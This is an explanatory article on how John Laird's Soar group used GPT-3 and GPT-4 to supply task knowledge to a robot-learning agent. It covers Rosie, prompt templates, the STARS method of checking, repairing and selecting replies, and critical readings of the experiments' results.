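# John Laird's work on large language models as a knowledge source for cognitive agents

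## Why did Laird's group turn to language models?

John Laird is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and co-director of the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor. In the early 1980s, he, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar, which Laird still develops. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes for perception, decision and learning on which programmers can build agents for many tasks. From 2021 to 2024, Laird and three colleagues at the Center, James Kirk, Robert Wray and Peter Lindes, studied how a Soar agent could learn new tasks by querying a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt. They worked mainly with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that current systems have long since surpassed.

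Wray and Kirk led the group's work on language models, though the Soar architecture is largely Laird's. Wray had earlier worked with Laird on Soar-controlled opponents for military training, and Kirk had written a 2019 dissertation on teaching agents new tasks through spoken-style instruction. Lindes worked on language. *Grounding Language for Interactive Task Learning* (Lindes, Mininger and colleagues, 2017) presented Lucia, a comprehension system that ties an instructor's words to things a robot can handle and places it can go. Wray led the group's first LLM paper, in 2021. Kirk is first author of most of the later ones listed in Soar's *Publications*, including the 2024 conference paper on STARS, the group's method for generating, checking, repairing and choosing LLM responses. Kirk, Wray and Lindes (2023) posted the first version of that paper as *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs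 for Robotic Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, which does not list Laird as an author.

### Soar, and what it lacked

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes in detail the several memories that a Soar agent uses. Working memory holds what the agent currently perceives, what it is trying to do, and the intermediate results of its reasoning. Semantic memory holds facts, such as a map of the building or the meaning of a word. Procedural memory holds skills as if–then rules, which fire whenever their conditions match the contents of working memory. Some rules propose an action (Soar's term is "operator"), others rank the proposals, and others carry out the selected one. Episodic memory accumulates snapshots of the agent's past.

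Suppose a robot has to reach the kitchen and can leave by either of two doors. If its rules rank one door above the other, it takes that door. If they do not, Soar registers an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace for reasoning about the choice. There the agent can use internal models of its actions to imagine going through each door, judge how close each outcome is to the kitchen, and look further ahead until it finds a route. This planning by search works only if the agent has a model of what its actions do and a description of the goal.

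Soar uses a mechanism called chunking to turn the result of such reasoning into a rule. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the facts about the original situation that the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Soar needs only one episode to learn the rule, which then fires without an impasse or search the next time its conditions hold.

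Chunking speeds up reasoning that the agent can already do, but it doesn't add facts about the world, such as where people keep their mugs. In 2022 Laird graded Soar against a list of abilities a humanlike agent should have and gave it a plain "no" for core and commonsense knowledge. He was unsure whether the cause was missing content or the architecture itself. After some forty years of work, he felt that what Soar most lacked was the ability to start from the architecture and a little innate knowledge and build itself into an agent competent across many tasks.

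### Rosie and the labor of teaching

Until then, the group had relied on a person to supply the knowledge. In interactive task learning (ITL), an agent learns a new task while performing it, from a human's natural-language instruction. The group's Soar agent for ITL, Rosie, dates from 2011 and descends from Instructo-Soar, a 1993 system. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (2016), by Shiwali Mohan, Kirk and Laird, describes an early task-learning agent from the same line of work, a table-top robot that moved small blocks among four places representing a pantry, a garbage bin, a table and a stove. Later versions of Rosie ran on mobile robots and in simulated buildings, and Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles. Its strength is one-shot learning, which means it can learn a task from a single episode and then repeat it without further help.

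*A Demonstration of Compositional Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger and Laird, 2022) shows how much the teacher has to explain in that single episode. Rosie was learning to guard a simulated barracks. The instructor first had to explain that inspecting a sentry post meant going there, turning on the lights, fetching an extinguisher, making sure there was a sentry, and turning off the lights. Raising a fire alarm required a separate lesson. To stand guard, Rosie had to ask who the relieving officer was, remember the answer, and inspect three places in a loop until that officer arrived. For the mess hall, the instructor had to add that condiments belong in the fridge and that plates on the table go in the sink, which meant also teaching "store" and "move". After that session, Rosie did the whole job again with no new instruction, even though its surroundings had changed.

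Much of what the instructor spelled out is knowledge that almost any adult has, such as that ketchup goes in the fridge. Other facts, such as the name of the relieving officer, are known only in the barracks. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2021), in *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents*, called this kind of teaching "tedious" because the agent needs everything explained. The teacher also had to choose words with care. Rosie understands only a restricted subset of English, and *VAL* (2023), which describes a rival task-learning system, pointed out that users might need training in what they can say to Rosie.

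Rosie detects when it lacks a piece of knowledge and asks for it, which made replacing its human teacher plausible. Wray and colleagues wanted to know whether something other than a person could answer its questions.

### The 2021 proposal

Researchers had already tried two other sources of knowledge for agents. An agent could read ordinary documents, which requires something close to full language understanding, or it could query a curated knowledge base such as Cyc, a large store of facts in a formal notation. Wray and colleagues placed LLMs between the two. They reasoned that an LLM covers more topics than a knowledge base, that its short answers are easier to convert into an agent's own notation than whole documents are, and that it is available when a human teacher is not.

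The 2021 paper describes a plan, as Laird's group had not yet connected an LLM to Rosie. They typed prompts into GPT-3 and other models themselves and considered how a robot in a house, an office or a warehouse could use the replies. Most of their comparison of LLMs with curated sources is a list of difficulties. The LLM's great advantage is its breadth, but its provenance is a problem. People check the entries in a knowledge base, whereas an LLM learns from uncurated text that very likely contains errors and contradictions, and nobody can trace a given answer to its origin. An agent also knows roughly what a knowledge base covers and how far to trust it, but doesn't know this about an LLM.

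A language model's answers also depend on how the prompt is worded. The researchers gave RoBERTa, a model that fills in a missing word, the sentence "A bay is used for" with a blank at the end. It suggested navigation, fishing and shipping. When they put the words "warehouse robot" in front of the same sentence, the first suggestions became storage, loading and maintenance. The model already contained the useful knowledge, but without those two words of context, an agent would have got an answer about coastal bays.

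Like Cyc, an LLM contains nothing about the agent's present surroundings, body, goals or plans, which are held only in the agent's own memories. The agent therefore has to describe its situation in the question and check the answer against it. An LLM also answers in free text, while a knowledge base returns results in a defined format that a program can read directly. Wray and colleagues added that an LLM's information stops at its training date and that the largest models have to be reached over a slow network connection, which matters when someone is waiting for the robot.

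One existing remedy was fine-tuning, which means training a model further for a particular kind of question. COMET, a fine-tuned model, learned to complete statements about causes and effects fairly well. Laird's group doubted that an agent could rely on this method, because the agent would meet many kinds of knowledge gap, some impossible to define beforehand, and could hardly stop to retrain a model for each one. They left fine-tuning as an option for question forms that recur across tasks and focused on prompting.

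### Six steps, planned and built

The proposal centers on a six-step process for getting knowledge out of an LLM and into an agent. Two years later, Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023) went through the same six steps in a symposium paper, *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*, and reported what existed by then. They had extended the instruction-taking agent to query the LLM directly, which was one of three ways they considered to connect the two. Their running example is a robot that has been told by its user to tidy the kitchen and is looking at a mug in the dish rack.

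The process begins when the agent *identifies a need*. It has a task and an object but no information about what "tidy" requires for this mug. It inherited from Rosie the ability to distinguish kinds of missing knowledge (a missing goal, a missing action, an unfamiliar word), and the kind determines what it asks.

Next, the agent *prompts* the LLM. It fills in a template with the task, the place and the object, puts worked examples before it, and sets parameters such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

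The agent must then interpret the reply. Suppose the LLM answers that the goal is for the mug to be in the cupboard and the cupboard to be closed. To the agent, this is a string of words until its language system turns it into symbols for a particular mug and a particular cupboard. The 2021 paper contains an early sign that prompts could help. When asked for the next subtask in moving a package into a cabinet, GPT-3 first gave a rambling reply about applying steps until one reaches the lowest level of goal. When the prompt included part of an earlier dialogue with Rosie, GPT-3 answered in the short commands that Rosie can parse: pick up the package, put it into the cabinet. Interpretation was still one of the main "pain points" in 2023. Whenever the parser failed on a reply, the researchers had to decide whether to push the LLM toward simpler language or improve the parser.

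The fourth step is to *verify* the answer, and here an LLM differs most from a human teacher. Rosie's designers had assumed an instructor who gives accurate information, talks about things actually present, uses words the agent understands and knows what they want. None of that reliably holds for an LLM. In 2021 Laird's group expected to rely on human feedback at first and automate the checking later. By 2023 the agent was testing replies itself, by simulating internally what it would learn from each. It left only the user's preferences for people to check. A can of beans could reasonably go in a cupboard or a pantry, and analyzing the LLM's answer can't reveal which one this household prefers, so the agent asks the user to confirm. *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024), which presents a system built without any human supervision, describes this approach as shifting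 the human's work from specifying goals to answering yes or no.

If the agent accepts the answer, it *encodes* it in two stages. It first acts on the answer by planning how to put the mug in the cupboard and carrying out the plan, which tests whether the new knowledge suits the task. It then reviews the steps it took, a process called retrospection, and chunking compiles that review into new rules. The next time the robot meets the same situation, the rules fire and the agent doesn't have to query the LLM again, which could give a different answer.

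Last, the agent *applies* the knowledge and *refines* it with experience. Kirk and colleagues wrote that they had not explored this step because they had met no significant problems that needed later correction. This is only partly reassuring, since their agents had learned a small range of tasks in settings the researchers controlled. If a household starts keeping its mugs in a different cupboard, a rule learned earlier will still send them to the old one.

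### The usage model

In the 2021 plan, Wray and colleagues placed a "usage model" above the six steps. This is the agent's own record of what a given LLM is good for and how best to question it. At its simplest, it lists when the LLM was trained and on what text. If an agent needs the name of the US president in 2021 but has access only to models with earlier training data, it can tell from this record that it should ask elsewhere. In time, the agent would add what it learned from experience about which subjects a model handles well, which style of prompt suits which gap, and which settings to use. Wray and colleagues concluded that successful use of an LLM would require such a record, though they conceded that even researchers did not yet know which characteristics it should capture.

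For every gap in its knowledge, the 2023 agent followed the same policy of asking the LLM first and turning to the human only when the LLM fell short. Kirk and colleagues expected that agents would eventually have to judge whether an LLM is the right source for a particular gap, but left that for later work. The fixed policy does little harm in kitchens and offices, because the agent checks the LLM's answers and then a person can reject any poor ones that remain. It would be a bigger problem where queries are slow or expensive, or where no one is available to reject a poor answer.

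## How does the agent question the model, and how much teaching does that save?

The templates that the agent fills in date from the 2021 plan, in which Wray and colleagues called the method template-based prompting (TBP). To find a goal, for example, the agent would insert the name of its task into a question beginning "What is the goal of". They also tried prompting by analogy. They told GPT-3 that the household robot's charger was in the garage and the office robot's was in the maintenance closet, and it completed a matching sentence about the warehouse robot with "storage room". The template that the group used a year later draws on both ideas by putting a solved example before the agent's own question.

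### One prompt, part by part

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the agent's prompt is text that stops just before the answer. *Improving Language Model Prompting in Support of Semi-autonomous Task Learning* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) gives the prompt for a robot that has to tidy a conference room and has noticed an empty soda can. A developer wrote the prompt's worked example, about delivering a package. The agent filled in the goal, place and object for the new task, and GPT-3 wrote the three steps in the right-hand column.

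| Part | Worked example | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver object | Tidy conference room |
| Place | I am in mailroom | I am in conference room |
| Object | Package addressed to Gary, in the mailroom | Can: empty, metal, soda, in the conference room |
| Step 1 | Pick up package addressed to Gary | Pick up can |
| Step 2 | Go to Gary's office | Take can to kitchen |
| Step 3 | Put package onto desk in Gary's office | Put can in recycling bin |

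The prompt runs these parts together in clipped phrases labeled "Goal", "Task context" and "Steps". The description of the can begins "Aware of can, can contents is empty", and the prompt ends with the number 1 and a period, so the natural continuation is a first step. The goal and the place keep the reply on tidying conference rooms, and the object narrows it to one thing the robot can see. The example shows that the answer should be a list of short commands, each with a verb the robot knows. Labels in parentheses mark where the example and the new task begin and end, and also let the software stop GPT-3 when the list is complete.

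When Kirk and colleagues removed the labels, GPT-3 suggested taking the can to the kitchen, throwing it away and washing hands, which makes sense for a person but not for a robot with one arm and a gripper. When they removed the example, it produced five steps. The first four were about cleaning the whole room, and only the last dealt with the can.

Even the full prompt led to an unnecessary trip to the kitchen. The conference room had its own recycling bin, but the group had deliberately left it out of the prompt. They also tested whether leaving it out was a good choice.

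### The 2022 prompting study

The study's three tasks were tidying a conference room, tidying a kitchen, and preparing a conference room for a banquet. The group added the banquet task because it is uncommon, which makes it more like the unusual jobs, specific to one place, that people would want to teach a robot.

Three of the authors rated each of roughly 400 replies in three ways. A reply was reasonable if they could imagine a setting where its steps would be valid. It was situationally relevant if it led to the outcome they had chosen for that object. Putting the soda can in the trash was reasonable but not relevant, because the room had a recycling bin. A reply was interpretable if the agent could parse it and link its words to things in the room. An instruction to put objects in "appropriate places" was not interpretable, because the agent can't connect "appropriate" with anything it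 perceives. The raters discussed disagreements until they agreed. They judged interpretability from their knowledge of the agent's language system, so those scores are informed estimates by people with a stake in the method.

Across all the settings in the main experiment, over 60% of the conference-room replies were both relevant and interpretable, so the agent could have learned from them without other help. The figure was around 40% for the kitchen and the banquet. The group had used the conference room for much of its early work on the prompts, and it added the other two tasks to check that its choices weren't specific to that one. The gap suggests that the choices were partly specific to the conference room, though the other tasks may be harder.

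The group had chosen the style of language beforehand, on less formal evidence. Colloquial questions often produced steps irrelevant to the robot's situation, and changing "a can" to "the can" could change the reply completely, with no pattern the researchers could find. Logic-like notation, such as "Located-on(can, table)", led GPT-3 to put the wrong objects in the slots. The terse style in the table worked best because GPT-3 copied it and the agent could read the result.

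GPT-3's responses were more reasonable and relevant with one worked example than with two or three, and about as interpretable. A single example seems to have been enough to set the format, while the others seem to have steered the responses away from the task at hand. However, the group used only a few examples (delivering a package, storing a package and fetching a printout) and conceded that some may have suited certain tasks or objects better than others.

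Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3 made little difference, but at 0.8 the replies became less reasonable and less relevant. The best combination was one example and a temperature of 0, with which more than 80% of conference-room replies were both relevant and interpretable. The group chose this combination after seeing the results, so the figure might well have been lower for a new set of objects.

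A smaller experiment, limited to the conference room, tested how much of the scene the prompt should describe. Partial context gives the location of the robot and of one object, as in the soda-can prompt. Full context lists everything the robot perceives. Partial context produced far more reasonable and relevant replies than full context or no context. Kirk and colleagues think a full description fills the prompt with irrelevant objects, while omitting the description leaves out facts that matter, such as whether a mug is on the table or already in the sink. They expected fuller context to work better for tasks like assembling furniture, where the objects have to fit together.

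Giving an object's properties, such as its material, along with its name made replies more reasonable but slightly less relevant than giving the name alone. GPT-3 apparently used the extra detail to produce sensible actions that weren't the ones the raters wanted.

The percentages come from the main experiment, which used text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available as a service. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set its withdrawal for January 4, 2024. Worked examples also help newer models less. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which tested text classification, found that four examples typically raised GPT-5.2's scores by 1–3%, but often raised those of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, by over 10%. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that examples with written-out reasoning significantly worsened the results of models specialized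 for reasoning. Its explanation is that examples distract a model that no longer needs their guidance, which is similar to what Laird's group suspected about GPT-3. However, neither paper tested replies that a robot's parser had to read, and an agent with a restricted grammar still needs some way to convey what it can understand.

### Generating a reply word by word

An example makes GPT-3 more likely to use words in the agent's vocabulary, but doesn't guarantee it. In a second version of the method, the agent intervenes while GPT-3 is generating the reply. After each step number, it requests a single word, which is almost always a verb with this template, and gets back the most likely candidates with their probabilities. For the first step with the soda can, these were "Pick" (48%), "Take" (40%), "Remove" (3%), "Throw" (1.6%) and "Put" (1.4%).

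The agent keeps every verb it knows that has a probability above 10%. If it knows "pick" but not "take", it adds "Pick" to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back, and GPT-3 completes the step from there. If two known verbs pass the threshold, the agent follows both and has several versions of the step to consider. If it knows none of the likely verbs, it accepts an unfamiliar one only if its probability is above 60%. It then moves on to the next step number and continues until GPT-3 produces the label that closes the task.

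Kirk and colleagues repeated the main experiment this way. More of the replies were interpretable, and the other ratings did not get worse. They called the method a "modest step", which seems right, since a familiar verb does not ensure that the rest of the sentence names an object in the room. The method also requires the model's word probabilities, which OpenAI still listed in mid-2023 among the features missing from its newer chat interface.

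### Asking for goals instead of steps

With the soda-can prompt, GPT-3 produces a list of steps, any of which can be wrong. The agent can work out the steps itself if it has a goal, so the group changed the template and its examples to get a goal instead. For a plastic bottle in the conference room, GPT-3 gave the goal as the bottle being in the recycling bin. The agent then searched possible action sequences, shortest first, and found that it could pick up the bottle and put it down in the bin. It also worked out that it had to approach the bottle and turn to face it before picking it up, so neither a person nor GPT-3 had to supply any of these steps.

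The group's next experiment built on this division of labor. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) compared six combinations of human instruction, search and GPT-3. The agent controlled a simulated mobile robot and had to learn to tidy a kitchen containing 30 objects. Success meant achieving 35 end states, such as a mug being in the cupboard or the fridge door being closed. The three conditions below show most directly what GPT-3 added.

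| Sources of knowledge | End states achieved | Words from the human | Instructions from the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search + LLM | 54.3% | 76 | 14 |
| Instruction + search | 100% | 603 | 40 |
| Instruction + search + LLM | 100% | 360 | 70 (43 of them "yes" or "no") |

Without a human to supply or approve goals, the agent achieved 19 of the 35 end states, though a person still gave 14 instructions to set up the task. The agent reached 100% in every condition where a human taught the goals, because the person could keep correcting it until it had the right goal. The useful comparison between those conditions is how much work the person had to do.

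### What GPT-3 saved the teacher

Adding GPT-3 to instruction and search cut the number of words the person used by 40%, from 603 to 360, but raised the number of instructions by 75%, from 40 to 70. The agent proposed goals from GPT-3, and the person accepted or rejected them, describing the right goal only when none of the proposals was right.

The paper's text gives 37 of the 70 instructions as something other than yes or no, but its table lists 43 yes-or-no answers, which leaves 27. The rest of the data supports 27, because the person gave 14 instructions to set up the task and described 13 goals. The person accepted GPT-3's suggestions for the other 13 goals. Without GPT-3, the person would have had to describe all 26, bringing the total to the 40 instructions in the table.

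By these counts, nearly all the savings came from the 13 goals that the person didn't have to describe. If each yes or no counts as one word, the person spent about 19 words on each goal they described with GPT-3's help, and about 20 without it. To get the 13 goals they didn't have to describe, the person had to judge 43 proposals and reject 30 of them.

The person avoided 13 descriptions but made 43 judgments, so GPT-3 saved effort only if judging a proposal took less than about 30% of the effort of giving a description. That is plausible when someone has to type sentences in the restricted English that the agent understands, but less plausible when the robot interrupts someone's other work 43 times with a suggestion that is usually wrong. The word count leaves out the time spent reading or listening to the proposals. Kirk and colleagues summarize the result as a reduction in human feedback.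 The person did use fewer words and give fewer full instructions, but did not have to respond less often.

In either case, the person teaches the task only once because of chunking, so the teaching would soon be worth the effort for a robot that tidies the same kitchen every evening.

The experiment covered a single simulated kitchen, and the agent handled each object independently. This suits putting away dishes, where the right place for a mug rarely depends on where the ketchup went. But the experiment provides no evidence about tasks in which one object's goal depends on another's. The prompting study had expected partial context to be insufficient for such tasks.

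The group itself judged template-based prompting "impractical" for an embodied agent, because people had to do so much correcting (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*). GPT-3's replies often contained language the agent couldn't parse, objects that weren't in the room or actions its body couldn't perform. A person had to reject these replies, along with goals that merely didn't suit the household, although the agent already knew enough about its own language, surroundings and body to catch many of the unusable replies itself.

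## How does the agent check, repair and choose among the answers?

In their 2024 paper, Kirk and colleagues set four requirements for a usable reply, so that the agent could filter out the rest. The agent must be able to interpret the reply with its own grammar and vocabulary. It must be able to ground the reply, which means linking each object mentioned to something it can perceive. It must be physically able to carry out the reply, which rules out two-handed jobs for a robot with one arm. The reply must also fit the user's preferences. A reply that meets the first three requirements is "viable", and one that meets all four is "situationally relevant".

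The agent can check viability itself, using knowledge it already has. In their 2023 symposium paper, Kirk and colleagues traced each check to Soar's memories. The agent uses semantic memory to parse the reply, working memory to ground it, and both to judge what the agent can do with an object.

The agent can't learn the user's preferences from these memories or the LLM, such as whether the can of beans goes in a cupboard or the pantry. A more capable LLM wouldn't solve this until someone told it about the user's kitchen. The problem didn't arise when a person taught Rosie every goal, because the instructor named their own cupboard.

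### One mug, step by step

The group's method is called STARS, short for Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection. In a technical appendix, Kirk and colleagues show how it handles a single mug in a dish rack. In the experiment, the right outcome for this mug is a place in the cupboard, with the cupboard door shut.

The agent fills in its goal template, and GPT-3's most likely answer is that the mug should be in the dishwasher, with the dishwasher turned on. The earlier agent got alternatives by raising the temperature, which produced many duplicates and more unusable replies. STARS uses beam search instead. Wherever GPT-3 gave its chosen token (a word or part of a word) a probability below 90%, the agent also tries each alternative above 5%. After "the mug is in the", GPT-3's probabilities were 48% for "dish" (the start of "dishwasher"), 27% for "cup", 21% for "cabinet" and 2% for "sink".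 The agent therefore resends the prompt with "cup" added, and GPT-3 completes the sentence with a closed cupboard. The agent then branches again at uncertain tokens in the new completion, up to a fixed depth. For the mug, this produced 13 candidate goals.

Next, the agent simulates learning from each candidate. It parses and grounds the sentence as it would a real instruction, then checks whether the objects have the properties the goal requires. For example, it must be able to grab any object it would have to move. Four of the 13 candidates passed: the mug in the cupboard or in the dishwasher, each with and without a closed door.

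| Fault | Rejected goals | Objection sent to GPT-3 | New viable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can't interpret the sentence | Mug in dishwasher, dishwasher "turned on" or "on"; mug in dish rack, rack "tidy" or "clean" | None | None |
| Unknown word | Mug in dishwasher, dishwasher "started" | "No. Unknown word started." | None |
| Object not in view | Mug in cabinet, cabinet closed | "No. Cannot see a cabinet." | Mug in drawer, drawer closed |
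| Impossible property or action | Mug in cupboard or dish rack, rack "empty"; mug in dish rack, rack in cupboard | "No. Rack is not grabbable." | Mug in dish rack |

To repair a goal, the agent sends GPT-3 a prompt containing the rejected goal, the objection to it and a worked example of a similar correction. It then runs a new beam search and checks the results. If a repaired goal also fails, the agent tries once more and then gives up. It doesn't try to repair sentences it can't interpret, because it has no specific fault to report.

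Repair added two viable goals for the mug, but both were wrong. GPT-3 gave one of them, leaving the mug in the dish rack, the highest average probability of the six viable goals. An agent that ranked goals by probability, as the TBP agent did, would have left the mug there. Kirk and colleagues present this as a case where their selection step helps. But before the repair, the most probable viable goal was the right one, the mug in the closed cupboard, so selection here solved a problem that repair had created.

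To choose among the viable goals, the agent numbers them from least to most probable and asks GPT-4 which is the most reasonable. It uses this order because GPT-4 seemed slightly biased toward the last option. GPT-4 chose the closed cupboard. The group used GPT-4 for this step because its choices were better and more consistent, but kept GPT-3 for the search because GPT-4 did not then provide token probabilities.

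With oversight, the agent asks the user whether the chosen goal is correct before acting on it. If the user says no, the agent removes that goal and GPT-4 chooses again. If the user rejects five goals, or the list runs out, the user has to state the right one. The agent then plans how to achieve the accepted goal, and chunking stores what it learns.

Besides preferences, Kirk and colleagues cite the risk of unsafe or biased LLM replies as a reason to keep a person involved. The viability checks offer little protection against unsafe replies because they test only whether the robot can do something. A goal of putting a metal fork in a microwave would pass if the robot knew the words, could see a microwave and could lift the fork. Only the user can veto a bad goal, although GPT-4 might choose a more sensible one.

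### The three-task experiment

The group tested STARS in a simulated kitchen and office, where a one-armed mobile robot learned three tasks: putting away 35 objects in the kitchen, storing 15 groceries from bags on the floor, and clearing 12 objects off a desk. Of the 58 kinds of object, four appeared twice in the kitchen, with a different target each time. For example, a mug in the dish rack belonged in the cupboard, but a mug on the counter counted as dirty and belonged in the sink or dishwasher.

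The experiment had eight conditions: TBP and STARS, each with and without oversight; three partial versions of STARS; and a second trial of each task after the agent had learned it. The completion rates below come from runs without oversight, and the word counts from runs with it.

| Task | Required end states | Completed, TBP | Completed, STARS | User's words, TBP | User's words, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
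| Tidy kitchen | 40 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 18 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organize office | 14 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

With oversight, both methods reached 100% on all three tasks, so, as in the 2022 experiment, the useful comparison is how much the user had to do.

Kirk and colleagues call the reduction in words modest, but their totals include the instructions that set up each task, which were the same for both methods. Without those 76 words, the user's total fell from 327 words to 51 for the kitchen and from 64 to 16 for the groceries, and all the remaining words were yes or no. For the office, it fell from 156 to 32, which included a description of one goal that the user still had to give.

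STARS also reduced the number of times the user had to respond. In the kitchen, the user judged 64 proposals with TBP, accepted a third of them and described 14 goals. With STARS, the user judged 51 proposals, accepted 69% and described no goals. In the 2022 experiment, GPT-3 had reduced the number of descriptions the teacher gave but required many more judgments. STARS reduced both compared with TBP, so it saves the user effort whichever of the two takes more work.

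The 2024 experiment had no condition in which a person taught every goal, so it doesn't directly measure how much instruction STARS saves. With TBP, the user needed about 19 words for each kitchen goal they described. At that rate, describing a goal for all 35 objects would take roughly 660 words, whereas STARS required 51 one-word answers.

In the second trial, the user said only the name of the task, such as "tidy kitchen". The agent achieved every end state without querying an LLM or asking the user anything, which shows that it retained what it had learned. The result is weak evidence that the knowledge transfers to new situations, because Kirk and colleagues don't report adding new objects or rearranging the room.

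### Which part of STARS does the work?

The partial versions of STARS show what each part contributes. All the figures below are for agents working without oversight.

| Version | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBP | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Search only | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search and selection | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search, analysis and repair | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
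| Full STARS | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |

Beam search alone did not help. It more than doubled the number of goals retrieved, but the agent still used the most probable one, whether or not it was viable. Asking GPT-4 to choose among unchecked goals was no better, and in the kitchen it was worse. In the office, the agent got a usable goal for only one of the 12 objects with this method. GPT-4 judged which goal was most reasonable, with no information about which sentences the agent could parse.

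Analysis and repair made the largest difference overall. With them, the agent had a usable goal for all 12 office objects. The group didn't test analysis without repair, so it's unclear whether the gain came mostly from rejecting bad goals or from finding new ones. Repair probably contributed something, because the full method found at least one situationally relevant goal for each of the 35 kitchen objects. Kirk and colleagues report that TBP found one for only 15, though that count may be slightly low, since the user accepted a TBP goal for 21 objects in the run with oversight.

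After the agent removed the unusable goals, having GPT-4 select from the rest raised completion by three of 18 end states in the groceries task and four of 14 in the office task. Selection made no difference in the kitchen. The agent couldn't tell a clean mug from a dirty one, so GPT-4 had no basis for choosing between the sink and the cupboard for a mug on the counter.

The group then told GPT-4, in three extra sentences of context, to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, that bottles and cans were empty, and that non-perishable food belonged in the pantry. Kitchen completion rose to 92.5%, or 37 of the 40 end states. The sentences are general versions of the rules that the experimenters had used to set the targets, so the result doesn't show that STARS could have worked out those rules itself. It does suggest that such advice is an efficient form of oversight, since STARS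 reached six more end states with 23 words of advice, compared with nine more from the 51 yes-or-no answers in the oversight run. Kirk and colleagues planned to let users give the agent such context directly.

STARS also used more LLM tokens than TBP. It needed about 140,000 to learn the kitchen task, compared with 41,000 for TBP, and nearly six times as many as TBP in the office. Over 97% of the STARS tokens were in text that the agent sent, because each new branch of the search repeats the whole prompt. The agent uses tokens only while learning, and it used none in the second trial.

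### Whose fault is an unusable reply?

More than 70% of the goals that STARS retrieved in the kitchen were not viable, and only 13% were situationally relevant. For the groceries, 58% were not viable and 14% were relevant. In the office, 85% were not viable and 5% were relevant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that an embodied agent can't rely on an LLM without checking its replies. That follows for their agent, but the percentages measure how well GPT-3's replies suited this agent, so they aren't error rates for GPT-3 itself.

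For the mug, the most probable of the 13 candidate goals was to put it in a closed cabinet. Most people would recognize this as the right answer, but the agent rejected it because it knew that piece of furniture as a "cupboard" and couldn't see anything called a cabinet. It also rejected a goal that put the mug in the cupboard and left the dish rack empty, because it applied "empty" only to things that hold liquid. Other rejected goals described the dishwasher as "started", "turned on" or "on". These are ordinary descriptions, though running the dishwasher was the wrong goal for this mug. GPT-3 made a real mistake when it suggested putting the dish rack itself in the cupboard.

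In the office, many replies failed because they mentioned "desk drawers" and the agent knew only "drawers". More of GPT-3's replies would have been viable if the agent had known more words. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the agent's language abilities were "fairly modest". They suggested that it could look up synonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings, but had not tried this. They had not yet tried comparing a reply with past actions in episodic memory either, or using planning to check whether a goal was achievable before accepting it.

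The agent's limited perception caused a different kind of error. Every goal that STARS used in the kitchen was at least reasonable, but the group counted a goal as reasonable if it would have made sense if the robot's sensing were not limited. The agent could therefore put a dirty mug away with the clean ones, and the goal would still count as reasonable. The agent makes this mistake because it lacks information about the mug, which a better parser or another repair prompt would not supply.

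The language problem persisted after STARS. In *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) asked ChatGPT for a simple scrambled-egg recipe and judged the reply extremely difficult for a typical robot language system, even one that verifies LLM replies. Lindes, who had worked on STARS, and Skiker proposed using the LLM as a translator as well. They gave ChatGPT three people's descriptions of a robot cooking a slice of potato, and it rewrote them as short commands. When the researchers said they didn't understand the phrase "make right" in one command, ChatGPT replaced it with "Walk forward" and "Turn right around counter". STARS uses the same kind of repair, but here the aim is to preserve the meaning in simpler words. Lindes and Skiker offered these examples to support their proposed system, which they had not yet tested on a robot.

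### How far the results reach

The whole experiment took place in simulation, with a robot that could grasp every object it had to put away. Kirk and colleagues argue that simulation is enough to study how an agent interprets, grounds and learns from goal descriptions. This seems fair for the language part of the problem, but the results are little guide to how a physical robot would perform, since it might misidentify a mug or drop it.

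The experimenters also decided where everything belonged, for a single imagined user with consistent preferences. This made the results easy to score, but it also means that a completion rate without oversight partly measures how often answers from GPT-3 and GPT-4 matched the experimenters' choices. The same agent would have scored differently for a household that keeps its cereal on the counter.

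The group ran most conditions only once because of the time and cost. They ran STARS without oversight ten times on each task. Completion averaged 77.5% in the kitchen, 93.9% for the groceries and 92.1% in the office, with standard deviations of about two percentage points. But the agent described an object only by its general location, such as "on the table", so it sent the same initial prompt for that object in every run. The result is therefore repeatable for these objects in these rooms, but the runs don't measure how much completion would vary from one kitchen to another.

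Kirk and colleagues did not compare STARS directly with SayCan, Inner Monologue or TidyBot, other systems that use LLMs to direct robots. Their reason was that those systems learn sequences of actions, while STARS learns descriptions of goals. An agent that has learned a goal can reach it by other steps when the situation changes. But the systems could still be compared, since an observer could check whether the mug ended up in the cupboard, however the robot had learned to put it there. Without such a test, the experiment shows that STARS improved on the group's earlier method, but not how it compares with the alternatives available at the time.

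## What do the results show about pairing a language model with an architecture?

STARS keeps the LLM outside the agent, which consults it as a source. In their 2023 symposium paper, Kirk and colleagues chose "direct extraction", in which the agent itself queries the LLM. They also considered two other arrangements. In "indirect extraction", a separate program queries the LLM in advance and saves the answers in a knowledge store for the agent to use later. In "direct knowledge encoding", the LLM writes the agent's knowledge as code, such as Soar rules, which goes straight into the agent's memory.

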